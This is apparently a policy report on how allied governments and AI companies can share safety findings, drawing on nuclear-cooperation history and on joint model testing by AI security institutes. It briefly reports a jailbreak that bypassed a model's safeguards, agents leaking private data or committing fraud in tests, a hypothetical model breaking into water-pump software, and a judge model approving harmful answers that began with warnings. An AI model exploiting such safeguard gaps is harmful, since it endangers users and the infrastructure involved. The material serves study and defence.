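A government can't take back knowledge the way it can ask for a machine back, because people can't forget on request. The Mutual Defence Agreement contains detailed rules for leftover nuclear fuel. If American material gets mixed with British material, Britain can meet its obligations by keeping an equivalent amount, because one kilogram of uranium can stand in for another of the same quality. The 2024 amendment's articles on exchanging, passing on and protecting information don't include a similar duty to return or destroy it.

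AI partners can do somewhat better if they agree on a method before sharing anything. Test questions could stay on the supplier's computers, where the partner's staff can use them without keeping a copy. If files have to be transferred, the agreement can set a deletion date and require a named person to confirm the deletion in writing. A written confirmation doesn't prove that no copies remain, so partners shouldn't rely on it for model weights.

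Deleting shared material can also leave behind systems the recipient has built from it. If a partner trains a filter on 5,000 examples of dangerous requests and then deletes the examples, the filter still contains much of what it learned from them, and someone with full access to it might recover some of the content. The supplier should decide at the start whether the partner may train anything on the material and, if so, whether the partner must delete the resulting systems too.

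### Approving recipients in advance

Applying for permission each time is slow, so governments sometimes approve a group of recipients in advance. The most ambitious recent attempt is part of AUKUS, a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021. American arms export rules normally require a licence for each transfer of military technology, but since September 2024 an exemption has let approved companies and agencies in the three countries trade most of this technology without a licence.

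Congress required the President to certify first that Australia and Britain had comparable export controls, according to Mondaq's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense and Sensitive Technology Trade With Australia*. An Excluded Technology List keeps some items, including missile technology, out of the exemption, according to the National Law Review's *DDTC Issues Long-Awaited Rule Implementing AUKUS*. The final version of the rule, in the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), still requires American approval before anyone sends the goods on to a fourth country. The same applies to products that a British company makes with American technical data. The department rejected a commenter's suggestion to allow onward transfers to NATO and other close allies.

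The evidence on whether the exemption works is mixed. The State Department points to more than 700 approved users in Australia and Britain. A witness told the UK Parliament that AUKUS had brought "really meaningful progress", including the licensing reforms. But Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum UK Parliament Hears* (2025) quotes Fred Thomas, a British member of Parliament, on what companies tell him: "There may be an approved list, but we still cannot really do anything." In April 2026 a parliamentary committee wanted more British companies, especially smaller ones, to use the reforms, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). It also found that AUKUS technology cooperation had so far "failed to deliver on its promise", according to Sky News' *UK's landmark defence pact with US and Australia is under threat* (2026).

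The number of approved users includes every organisation that may use the exemption, whether or not it does. The number of transfers and the time saved on each would be better measures. The committee's complaint about technology cooperation also covers money and management, so licensing is not the only problem. Removing a licence requirement seems to help only when the excluded list is short and smaller organisations can afford to comply.

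An AI version of the AUKUS arrangement could approve a few government institutes by name and let them receive test results and temporary model access from any participating company. It would need fewer approved users than AUKUS, because only a handful of allied bodies test advanced models. It would also need a faster way to revise the list of exclusions.

### American export law and AI models

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published its first export control on model weights. It applied to unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it gave easier terms to companies based in 18 close partners, including Britain and Japan. That May, under a new administration, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

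Thirteen months later, on 12 June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by any foreign national. Fable 5 is a version of the same model with safeguards that make it suitable for the public. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own staff. To be sure of complying, the company turned both models off for every customer. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

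The order could apply to people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as exporting it to that person's country. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model after US government bans foreign*, cites an Axios report that Anthropic would need a licence even for transfers within the United States. The order also covered people who only used the models and never received the weights, which made it much broader than the 2025 rule. It would therefore restrict the supervised access that lets a partner test a model without being able to copy it.

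Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific reason. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and argued the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the Commerce Department didn't respond to Gold's request for comment. On 1 July Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access as Commerce Department Lifts Export*, reported that the department had lifted the controls, still without an explanation.

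Allies had little protection from the order. Anthropic's statement mentions no exception for them, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Read literally, the order would have stopped the institute's foreign staff from examining the suspected jailbreak when a second opinion would have been useful. Allied companies and public bodies that had built the models into their systems lost access to them without notice. The abandoned 2025 rule had at least distinguished between allies and everyone else.

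The episode lasted less than three weeks and may have been an exception, but an ally that depends on American models now has reason to ask for guaranteed access. The simplest guarantee would be a standing licence for named institutes, valid even when the government suspends access for the public. The United States might resist if it feared that an institute's staff would leak the flaw, so the licence could require security clearances and limit access to a secure site. Such a licence wouldn't help ordinary foreign customers, whom the government may have good reason to cut off in an emergency.

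### What companies may tell one another

Companies face fewer legal problems than governments when sharing information domestically, but they still have to consider confidentiality and competition law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its member companies had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers weaknesses in models and safeguards, attempts to attack or misuse models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. With a shared agreement, companies don't have to negotiate a new confidentiality contract whenever one finds a problem. But the agreement is voluntary, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share.

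Competition law stops rivals from coordinating on matters where they should compete. A company that tells its rivals about a new jailbreak is unlikely to get into trouble. But if companies discuss release dates or agree not to launch a model before March, they may be restricting supply, even if their motive is safety. They can lower this risk by sharing technical findings through a neutral body and making release decisions separately. Lawyers for each company should approve the agenda, because discussing a dangerous capability can easily lead to discussing when to release it.

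Governments can provide more certainty. An American law of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats, but it is temporary, and Congress let it lapse for several weeks in 2025. It would also suit information about stolen passwords better than information about a model's knowledge of biology. The Defense Production Act allows the American government to approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Neither law binds European or British competition authorities, so companies making an international agreement need legal advice in each jurisdiction.

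### One test result on its way to an ally

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model. In 4 of 20 attempts, the model breaks into a copy of the software that water companies use to control their pumps. The company's report contains the score, the method its testers used, and logs that show each break-in step by step. British and Dutch water companies use the same software.

| Handover | Rule that applies | What passes |
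|---|---|---|
| Testers to foreign colleagues in the company | Export law on deemed exports, if the technology is controlled | The score, and the rest only to staff whom a licence covers |
| Company to the US government | Voluntary disclosure, then trade secrets law | The full report |
| Civilian officials to intelligence agencies | Classification rules | The full report, plus a secret list of exposed pumping stations |
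| United States to Britain | Security agreement between the governments, and the company's terms | The score, the software's name and, if the company agrees, the method |
| Britain to the Netherlands | Third-party rule | Nothing until Washington agrees |

The company doesn't have to tell the government about the result. Gold reports that a 2026 executive order asks companies to share models with advanced cyber skills up to 30 days before other partners get access, but compliance is voluntary. If the company does share its report, it should mark the commercially sensitive parts. American officials who disclose trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, so they need to know which parts they can't forward without it. The company should also state whether they may give the method to Britain. If it waits until Britain asks, its lawyers will only start reviewing the report then, while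 the pumps are still exposed.

Officials then add a list of what they know about the pumping stations. They can classify the list, but ordinary classification rules apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so the company's score doesn't become secret just because it appears beside the list. Keeping the two in separate documents makes the score easier to share. If the test had been about nuclear weapon design, the company's findings might have been restricted data from the start, and officials could have shared them only through one of the exceptions in the Atomic Energy Act.

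British officials receive the score and see that the Netherlands is in danger too. They ask Washington for permission to warn the Dutch, and Washington must ask the company, because the information came from the company's private tests. If each takes three days to answer, Dutch water companies remain exposed for six days after Britain knows. The company and both governments could avoid this delay by approving a short warning at the same time as the full report. The warning would name the software and recommend disconnecting it from the internet, without mentioning the model, the score or the method.

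After the software's maker fixes the flaw, the British testers delete any logs they received and confirm this in writing. They keep the score because they need it for comparison with later models. Washington keeps a list of everyone who received the score. If the company later discovers that its copy of the pump software lacked a standard security setting, and that the true result was 1 in 20, Washington can use the list to send every recipient the correction.

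## Building working contact between technical staff

Even when an engineer is legally allowed to answer a foreign colleague's question, the colleague may be unable to use the answer. Documents leave out much of what engineers know, such as which fault to suspect first when a device fails. People pick up this tacit knowledge by working together. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

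*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) uses tacit knowledge to explain why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some countries and not others, even though an accidental nuclear explosion would endanger many countries. Friendship doesn't explain the pattern, since the United States described permissive action links to the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War but withheld later versions from Pakistan while the two countries were working together against al-Qaeda.

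### Why simple devices travel as ideas

An engineer who hears that another country puts combination locks on its nuclear weapons can design one for his own country's weapons. The first such locks, called permissive action links, were simple electromechanical switches that kept a weapon's arming circuit open until someone entered the right code.

Later links are much harder to share. They use longer codes, disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts, and sit deep inside the warhead, where a thief can't easily bypass them. In Ding's account, this complexity creates two problems. First, the recipient needs tacit knowledge, because its engineers can't learn from a written description how to make the parts reliable. Second, the device is so integrated with the rest of the weapon that engineers can't discuss it for long without discussing the warhead's design. The supplier may give away its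 own secrets, and the recipient may have to reveal details of the weapon it wants to protect.

Engineers who regularly work side by side pass on know-how and learn which questions a partner is free to answer. Officials who have watched them keep to the rules are more willing to let them discuss sensitive subjects. Ding therefore expects countries to share simple devices even if their engineers don't know one another, but to share complex ones only where regular, trusted contact already exists.

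He uses archival documents and 20 interviews to trace how officials made their decisions in four cases, which differ in how complex the technology was and how much contact the engineers already had.

| Case | Technology | Earlier contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Early permissive action links: simple | Very little | The United States shared the idea |
| China, 1990–1999 | Modern links: complex | Limited | The United States did not share them |
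| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Modern links: complex | Very little | The United States withheld them but gave simpler help |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead monitoring and related safety systems: complex | Regular | The two countries developed and tested systems together |

### Moscow, Beijing and Islamabad

In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to install them too, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as an American one. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, discussed the locks in a speech at the University of Michigan, so no American engineer had to visit a Soviet laboratory to share the idea. Soviet weapons later had coded locks, but it is hard to know how much the American description influenced them. The case is better evidence that the United States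 was willing to share a simple idea than that sharing it made Soviet weapons safer.

American and Chinese nuclear scientists knew each other better than American and Soviet scientists had in 1962. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, describes their early meetings. A Chinese delegation of 12 visited Los Alamos in July 1978, and one member gave a talk about the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. Another Chinese group came in June 1979 to learn about solar and geothermal energy, and the hosts kept the group away from classified work.

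Personal ties made these visits easier. The physicist Yang Fujia, who came with the 1978 delegation, had worked in 1964 in the same Copenhagen research group as a Los Alamos scientist. Yang became the main go-between for Los Alamos and the Chinese weapons programme, although few people even in China knew of his connection to the programme.

But most of this contact concerned basic physics and energy. The two countries' weapons laboratories set up a direct programme only in the mid-1990s, and it ended within a few years amid the spying accusations of the 1999 Cox Report. The United States never shared modern permissive action links. By Ding's reasoning, the engineers had too little experience discussing weapons together to handle a technology so close to the warhead.

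Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might seize one. Someone would have had to fit a modern permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorized use, to each Pakistani warhead. Pakistan didn't want Americans near its warheads, and it had reason to fear that an American lock would contain a hidden off switch. The United States instead gave it about $100 million of simpler help, including night-vision goggles, radiation detectors and training. Pakistani guards could use all of this without showing anyone a weapon.

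Pakistan is probably the most informative of the four cases. The same two governments agreed on simple help but failed to agree on complex help, so the general state of their relations can't explain the difference.

### Measuring a bomb together in 1988

Contact between American and Soviet weapons scientists began with a dispute about measurement. In 1974 the two countries signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to the force of 150,000 tons of TNT, but by 1987 neither had ratified it. The American government preferred to measure tests on site, while the Soviet government preferred to use seismic waves recorded at a distance. Some American scientists thought seismic measurement was already good enough, and suspected that opponents of a complete test ban were exaggerating the method's uncertainties.

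The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how the US and Soviet governments sent senior weapons specialists to Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. They agreed to explode one nuclear device at each country's test site and let both teams measure both explosions. The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second was at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, that September.

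In the American method, technicians lower a cable into the ground near the device. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface time electrical pulses to measure how much is left. A stronger explosion crushes the cable faster. In the same rock, an explosion eight times as powerful produces the same shock at twice the distance, so scientists can calculate the explosion's size from the speed of the crushing.

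The cable could also pick up the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, and Soviet scientists feared that this would reveal something about their weapon. Yevgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, recalls in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023) that his side found it hard even to state the worry without disclosing something sensitive. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the pulse, which the measurement didn't need.

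The American and Soviet teams spent much longer together than the two nuclear explosions required. The United States had 34 technicians at the Soviet site in July, and six Soviet scientists had been in Nevada for three earlier tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. A photo caption in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* lists one load of American measuring equipment at 130,000 pounds. The Soviet hosts let the Americans bring their own drilling rig and bore the hole to their own standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Nevada test cost $25 million.

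Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the measurements mattered less than the chance for "interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". His later career supports this view, although participants tend to speak well of their own projects. As Russia's minister of atomic energy, he signed the agreement in December 1994 that let the two countries' laboratories discuss warhead safety.

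### From a sideline chat to a formal exchange

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and in 1992 the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites. Scientists from Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart at Sarov started joint experiments in basic physics, a subject that was useful to both sides and fairly safe to discuss. These contacts began the lab-to-lab programmes, in which the laboratories dealt with each other directly.

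The subject of warheads came up almost by accident in December 1992. A Russian delegation was in New Mexico to discuss containers and a storage site for nuclear material, and asked for a separate conversation about the difficulties of taking warheads apart. Paul White of Los Alamos, who had met Soviet scientists during the Geneva talks, took the request to Washington.

While the governments considered it, Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, started work with the permission of the State and Energy departments. Its vice-president, Roger Hagengruber, took $1 million from the weapons budget to pay for an office and some first projects. Until then, his colleague David Nokes said, the work had been "nobody's day job". In July 1993 six Americans met about 30 Russians in Yekaterinburg. They planned workshops on risk assessment and safe transport,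 and decided that they needed a glossary. By the end of September they had 40 small projects under way, together worth $500,000.

The glossary was sensible, because translation can hide a disagreement. The Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* describes a conference two decades later at which experts were still discussing what "sustainability" meant. Russians used the word for repairs, maintenance and spare parts, while Americans meant mainly the procedures and staff that keep a security system improving.

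Rodion Voznyuk, a Russian weapons analyst, says the early workshops also reassured his laboratory's security staff that scientists could talk without breaking the rules. Formal negotiations began in February 1994 and took only three rounds. The two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange that December, and it came into force in June 1995.

The agreement had three working groups, each with one American and one Russian chair. The groups dealt with dismantling warheads, protecting them in storage and transport, and handling accidents and sensitive information. Olga Vorontsova of the Sarov laboratory says the participants worked with three categories of information: what they could never exchange, what only American and Russian specialists could see, and what anyone could see. Engineers who know these categories before a meeting don't have to decide on the spot whether a question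 is safe to answer.

Contact can also help engineers find out which simple ideas are worth sharing, which fits Ding's theory less neatly. At a workshop in 2000 on dismantling warheads safely, American specialists explained how they removed high explosive that sticks to other components when a warhead is taken apart. They dissolved it with dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent. A Russian specialist announced that the United States "has given us a gift". By Ding's theory, the two sides needed no earlier contact to share a solution this simple. But without years of meetings, the Russians might never have admitted to the problem, and the Americans might never have thought to mention the solvent.

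Contact can also create false expectations. After a meeting between Mikhailov and the American energy secretary, the Russians believed the United States would supply them with fast modern computers. The State and Commerce departments prohibited such exports, and the Russians remained unhappy about it for years.

### How TOBOS worked

The most ambitious project involved AMIS, a system for monitoring warheads in their containers. Russian weapons institutes and companies designed it, and an institute in Moscow worked on it with Sandia. Greg Mann of Sandia says the two organizations "jointly established" it, while his Russian colleague Andrey Sviridov calls it a Russian system. Both descriptions could be right if the Americans mainly gave advice.

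Sandia was developing a similar system, the T-1. Each laboratory sent its equipment to the other for testing, and the tests showed that both systems worked and did much the same job. The exchange gave each side an independent assessment of its system without requiring Russia to put American equipment on its warheads, which would obviously have raised concern about hidden transmitters.

The next step was to test whether the Russian system worked in military use, through a project called TOBOS (from the Russian for "technologies to ensure the safety of hazardous systems"). It brought in the 12th Main Directorate, the part of Russia's defence ministry that looks after nuclear warheads. The directorate's specialists tested versions for storage sites, road vehicles and trains at a military research centre near Saint Petersburg. According to Sviridov, the ministry introduced some of the technology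 at its own facilities after the project ended.

Other joint work had less practical effect. The laboratories ran dozens of projects on how one country could confirm that the other was dismantling warheads, but White says neither government ever used the results. TOBOS had an advantage because its future users were testing it and Russia wanted it for its own purposes.

The results of the whole effort are much harder to assess. Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, points out that none of the disasters the West feared in the 1990s happened in the Russian nuclear complex. There were no serious nuclear accidents, and nobody stole or sold a weapon. He says cooperation played a critical part in preventing these disasters. However, Russian guards and officials were also trying to prevent them, and nobody can observe what would have happened without American help.

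### How well the theory holds up

Four cases are very few for testing a theory with two conditions. The claim that complexity matters rests mostly on comparing the Soviet Union in the 1960s with China and Pakistan, and the claim that contact matters rests mostly on comparing Russia with the same two countries. If Russia was unusual for some other reason, the claim about contact loses its main support. Ding's interviews and documents partly make up for this, since they let him check whether officials were worried about complexity and trust when they decided. But former officials may remember their reasons as more technical and less political than they were.

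The cases also involve different devices. Russia got help with monitors that sit in a warhead's container, whereas a modern permissive action link goes inside the warhead, so Americans may have found the monitors easier to discuss with any country. The cases differ legally too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states but not Pakistan, so American lawyers had more reason to object to work on Pakistani warheads.

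The most serious rival explanation is the Soviet collapse, which made Americans afraid that warheads would be stolen and left Russian laboratories short of money. Yuri Barmakov, who ran the Moscow institute, admits that curiosity and "materialistic interest" first drew it to the Americans, and that even small contracts were a great help. Perhaps these pressures led the two countries to cooperate, and the friendships came afterwards.

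Ding replies by comparing the cases. The Soviet Union got the idea for permissive action links when it was neither collapsing nor friendly, and American fear about Pakistan's weapons was not enough to produce complex cooperation. The timing of the joint measurements also supports his argument, because they took place in 1988, before the Soviet collapse. The comparison shows that danger and need aren't sufficient for cooperation, but not that contact has an effect separate from politics, since the scientists met in 1988 only because relations were already improving under the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Rady Ilkaev, who led the Sarov laboratory's early work with the Americans, also says that approval from the countries' top leaders removed most of the bureaucratic obstacles.

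A comparison within Russia avoids some of these difficulties. The weapons laboratories had known American scientists since 1988 and were negotiating an exchange on warhead safety by 1994. The 12th Main Directorate had no direct technical talks with the Americans until April 1995, according to the Stimson Center, and it approached them with suspicion. Its first project was 50 kilometres of security fencing with sensors, and it joined the more complex monitoring work only later. Both organisations went through the same national collapse, but the laboratories had more contact with the Americans and reached sensitive subjects sooner. Ding would predict this, although an organisation that guards live warheads would probably be more cautious anyway.

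Building trust with the directorate took a lot of effort. In a Stanley Center account (2023), a former American project leader writes that he led more than seven technical trips to Russia in just over four years and that project teams made about six more. The two sides also held a teleconference every two weeks. Annual spending rose from $3 million for the first project to more than $50 million. Because money and contact grew together, their effects are difficult to separate.

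The third objection to relying on contact is that it also yields intelligence. One example is Harold Agnew, who ran Los Alamos two directors before Hecker. At a dinner in Washington in 1979, he told a Chinese physicist that he was interested in "defense science", without knowing that the man had helped to lead China's bomb project. Agnew later visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, the first Westerner to do so. He asked for some of the rock that the Chinese had drilled out, and took it home. American scientists wanted to know about the rock because it affects the seismic waves from a test, and therefore estimates of the test's size.

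The Chinese hosts shared this information willingly, but they may not have realised how useful it was. The Chinese side can learn from the Americans just as easily. Hecker rejects the common American belief that China built its arsenal mainly by stealing American secrets, and argues that this belief underestimates Chinese scientists. He is well informed, but he also helped to run laboratories that the accusation makes look careless. Even if China made most of its progress alone, it could still have learned something valuable from visits.

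This danger of exposing a weapon's design is one reason Ding gives for why complex devices need trusted partners. But trust doesn't remove the danger, because even a trustworthy engineer reports to a government and may have to write down what he saw. Lev Ryabev, a senior Russian nuclear official, says that the scientists were experienced professionals who "knew where the boundaries lay". Such experience protects more against careless remarks than against a partner who is patiently collecting small facts. The cable filter of 1988 was better protection because it would have worked even if the Americans had been trying to spy.

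### Does AI safety depend on tacit knowledge?

There is little direct evidence on this. Nobody seems to have followed an AI safety method from laboratory to laboratory and recorded who could make it work, as Collins did with lasers. Research on machine learning in general provides some clues.

Edward Raff, a machine-learning researcher, tried to reproduce 255 published papers without using their authors' code, and succeeded with about 64%. For 50 of the papers, he wrote to the authors with questions. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors answered, and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. This large gap suggests that contact helps, though authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers. The results also date from 2019, when experiments were much smaller than the training of today's leading models.

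In 2020 researchers, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared two algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They found that most of the advantage of the newer algorithm, PPO, came from small details in its code, not from the main change its inventors had described. Developers later used PPO to train language models from human feedback. A foreign laboratory that read only the inventors' description could easily have missed the importance of those code details.

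Anyone could find these details in the code, so they were not strictly tacit. In nuclear engineering, a machinist's feel for a material is hard to write down, but much of an AI engineer's know-how ends up in code, settings and records of failed experiments. Companies could hand these over without sending anybody abroad, but they usually keep them secret because the same files would help a competitor build a better model.

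Tacit knowledge also seems to be a modest barrier, because others catch up quickly. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models lag by only a short time, which would be surprising if outsiders needed years of apprenticeship. But these outsiders include experienced engineers, some of whom have moved between leading companies. A government laboratory with few such people might have more trouble.

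### Which AI safety measures need joint work

Ding's theory suggests asking of any AI safety measure whether a competent engineer could build it from a description, and whether engineers can discuss it without exposing the model it protects. The answers below are judgements, since nobody has tested the theory on AI.

| Safety measure | What a description can provide | What requires joint work |
|---|---|---|
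| Two people must approve any copying of model weights | The whole idea | Almost nothing |
| Emergency plan for cutting off an AI agent | The steps, and who may order them | Rehearsals, which each country can run on its own systems |
| Filter that blocks dangerous requests | The general design | Choosing examples and deciding how strict to be |
| Monitor that watches agents for rule-breaking | The types of behaviour to look for | Learning from real records which alarms matter |
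| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | The published method | Finding out why a particular model still fails |

The approval rule is the closest equivalent to an early permissive action link. A rival that hears about the rule can adopt it the same week without learning anything about how anyone's models work, so a government that wants its rivals to have such a rule could just publish a good one.

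A filter setting that works in one place may fail in another. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and its filter catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will block 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If biologists make up more of a foreign partner's users, the same filter might wrongly block 3%, or about 30,000 requests, and the partner's staff might switch it off. Engineers who have run such a filter know how to adjust it, but to explain this fully they may have to say which dangerous requests still get through.

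Training a model to refuse requests is most like a modern permissive action link. It changes the model itself, so an engineer helping a partner find out why the training failed may need to see the partner's data, methods and test results. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also less reassuring here, because a Russian engineer could learn to monitor a container without learning to build a better bomb, whereas someone who learns to fix safety training also learns a good deal about training in general. Trust between the engineers doesn't prevent this capability spillover. Rivals should probably rely on published research for such help, or practise on a model that anyone can already download.

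RAND advises staying away from technical subjects, but it also concludes from the case of permissive action links that earlier contact between experts can be critical when cooperation becomes necessary. A government can follow both pieces of advice by sending engineers as well as diplomats to work on safer topics such as incident reporting. People who write an incident form together, for example, will learn each other's vocabulary and find out who answers questions honestly.

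Technical staff would need to start building contact well before a crisis. More than six years passed between the Nevada test and the signing of the warhead agreement, and TOBOS came later still. AI models go out of date much faster, but a shared glossary and a list of people to call can stay useful through several generations of models. Some American and Chinese nuclear security specialists already know each other. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation, strategic competition has derailed official contact on nuclear security, but specialists from the two countries still met near Beijing in July 2026. These nuclear specialists could tell AI engineers how to arrange a visit that both governments' security services will accept.

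AI companies would have to release staff for this work, who change jobs more often than weapons scientists did. A government could pay for a small permanent team, as Sandia did with its $1 million, and send at least two people to every meeting so that one resignation doesn't end the relationship. Security officers from both countries should attend the early meetings. They are the most likely to stop the exchange later, and the Russian experience suggests that watching careful engineers at work can change their minds.

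## Testing models jointly

Engineers at AI security institutes already work with foreign colleagues by testing the same model and comparing results. Between October 2024 and July 2025, they completed three joint exercises on models that raised few security concerns. American and British testers have also examined unreleased models together, which is more sensitive and requires the developer's permission.

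### How a joint test works

Suppose three institutes want to know whether an AI agent that handles email will leak private information. They first have to agree on what counts as a leak. For example, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, ask whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The answer determines whether an agent that does this passes or fails the test.

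The institutes then choose tasks, translate them and fix settings such as the model's version, its instructions, the tools it can use, the maximum length of its answers, and its "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is. They also agree on how to score the answers. Often a second AI model judges all the answers and people check its judgements. Each institute can then run the test on its own computers. If the institutes' scores differ, they compare code and logs until they find the cause.

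| Step | What partners exchange | What a partner can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What they want to know, and what counts as failure | Intelligence that prompted the question |
| Tasks | Public test questions and translations | Private questions, especially about weapons |
| Settings | Model version, instructions, tools and limits | Its best elicitation techniques |
| Scoring | Marking guide and the judge model's instructions | Model answers that would teach a dangerous skill |
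| Running the test | Little or nothing | Access to its computers |
| Comparison | Scores, code and logs | Logs that show a successful attack step by step |

A partner can keep its own test questions private and still take part, provided there are enough public ones. Keeping questions private also stops developers from training later models on them. Withholding the test settings does more damage, because then nobody can tell whether the model or the test caused a difference between two scores. Canada's institute takes a similar view, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and wants testers to publish their aims and methods but withhold jailbreak details and sensitive data on weapons or hacking.

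### The network of institutes

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes for this work in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its founding statement (2024), the network described its members as technical organisations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions.

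The United States hosted the launch and helped lead the first exercise, but it did not participate in the second or third. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It still contributed indirectly to the third exercise, which used hacking tests that CAISI had adapted and published.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator. Dropping "safety" from the name also brought it closer to the Trump administration's language.

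All ten founding members, including the United States, still belonged to the network when it met in Seoul in July 2026. It had just completed its first guidance document, which advises independent testers on choosing tests, keeping results comparable and getting the best performance out of a model. Members planned to work next on guidance for testing agents. In 2026 they seem to have published only guidance and essays on method and to have run no fourth joint exercise, so they produced fewer shared results than in 2025.

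### Three exercises

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, and questions in 14 languages |
| Languages, 2025 | Singapore, with extra runs by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| Agents: leaks and fraud, 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
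| Agents: hacking, 2025 | Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office | Two open-weight models, both unnamed | 119 challenges |

The pilot used easy public tests because the institutes wanted to learn how to work together. Their technical staff met every week. On the mathematics test, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

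Chance can't explain Singapore's low score. For a test with n questions and a success rate p, the standard error, or typical random error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). The mathematics test has 1,319 questions, so the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points for Singapore's score and 0.5 for the United States' score. The standard error of the difference between them is about 1 point, and the difference was 6.5 points. When the three teams compared code and logs, they found they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different methods to extract its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

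The three teams got different scores on the reading test because they prompted the model differently, not because one of them made an error. The American team wrote more detailed instructions and told the model to reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. The American score is a better guide to what a determined user could get from the model, while the other two are closer to what a casual user would get. A government that receives only one of these scores could easily misjudge the model.

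In the second exercise, participants translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether models' safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and jailbreaks were the biggest weakness. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

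The exercise also showed why native speakers are useful. The judge model's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often approved answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. Canadian reviewers, who handled Cantonese, found that one test for copyright violations used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

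The third exercise tested agents. On the leak and fraud tasks, the larger model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average, and the smaller one in about 23%. These rates are well below those in the second exercise, but the models and tasks differed, and some failures came from broken tools rather than unsafe behaviour.

Differences between languages were harder to interpret. The larger model passed 57.1% of the tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a gap of 9.7 points. With 156 tasks in each language, a simple calculation suggests that chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 11 points. A task-by-task comparison could detect a smaller gap, but each test was run only once.

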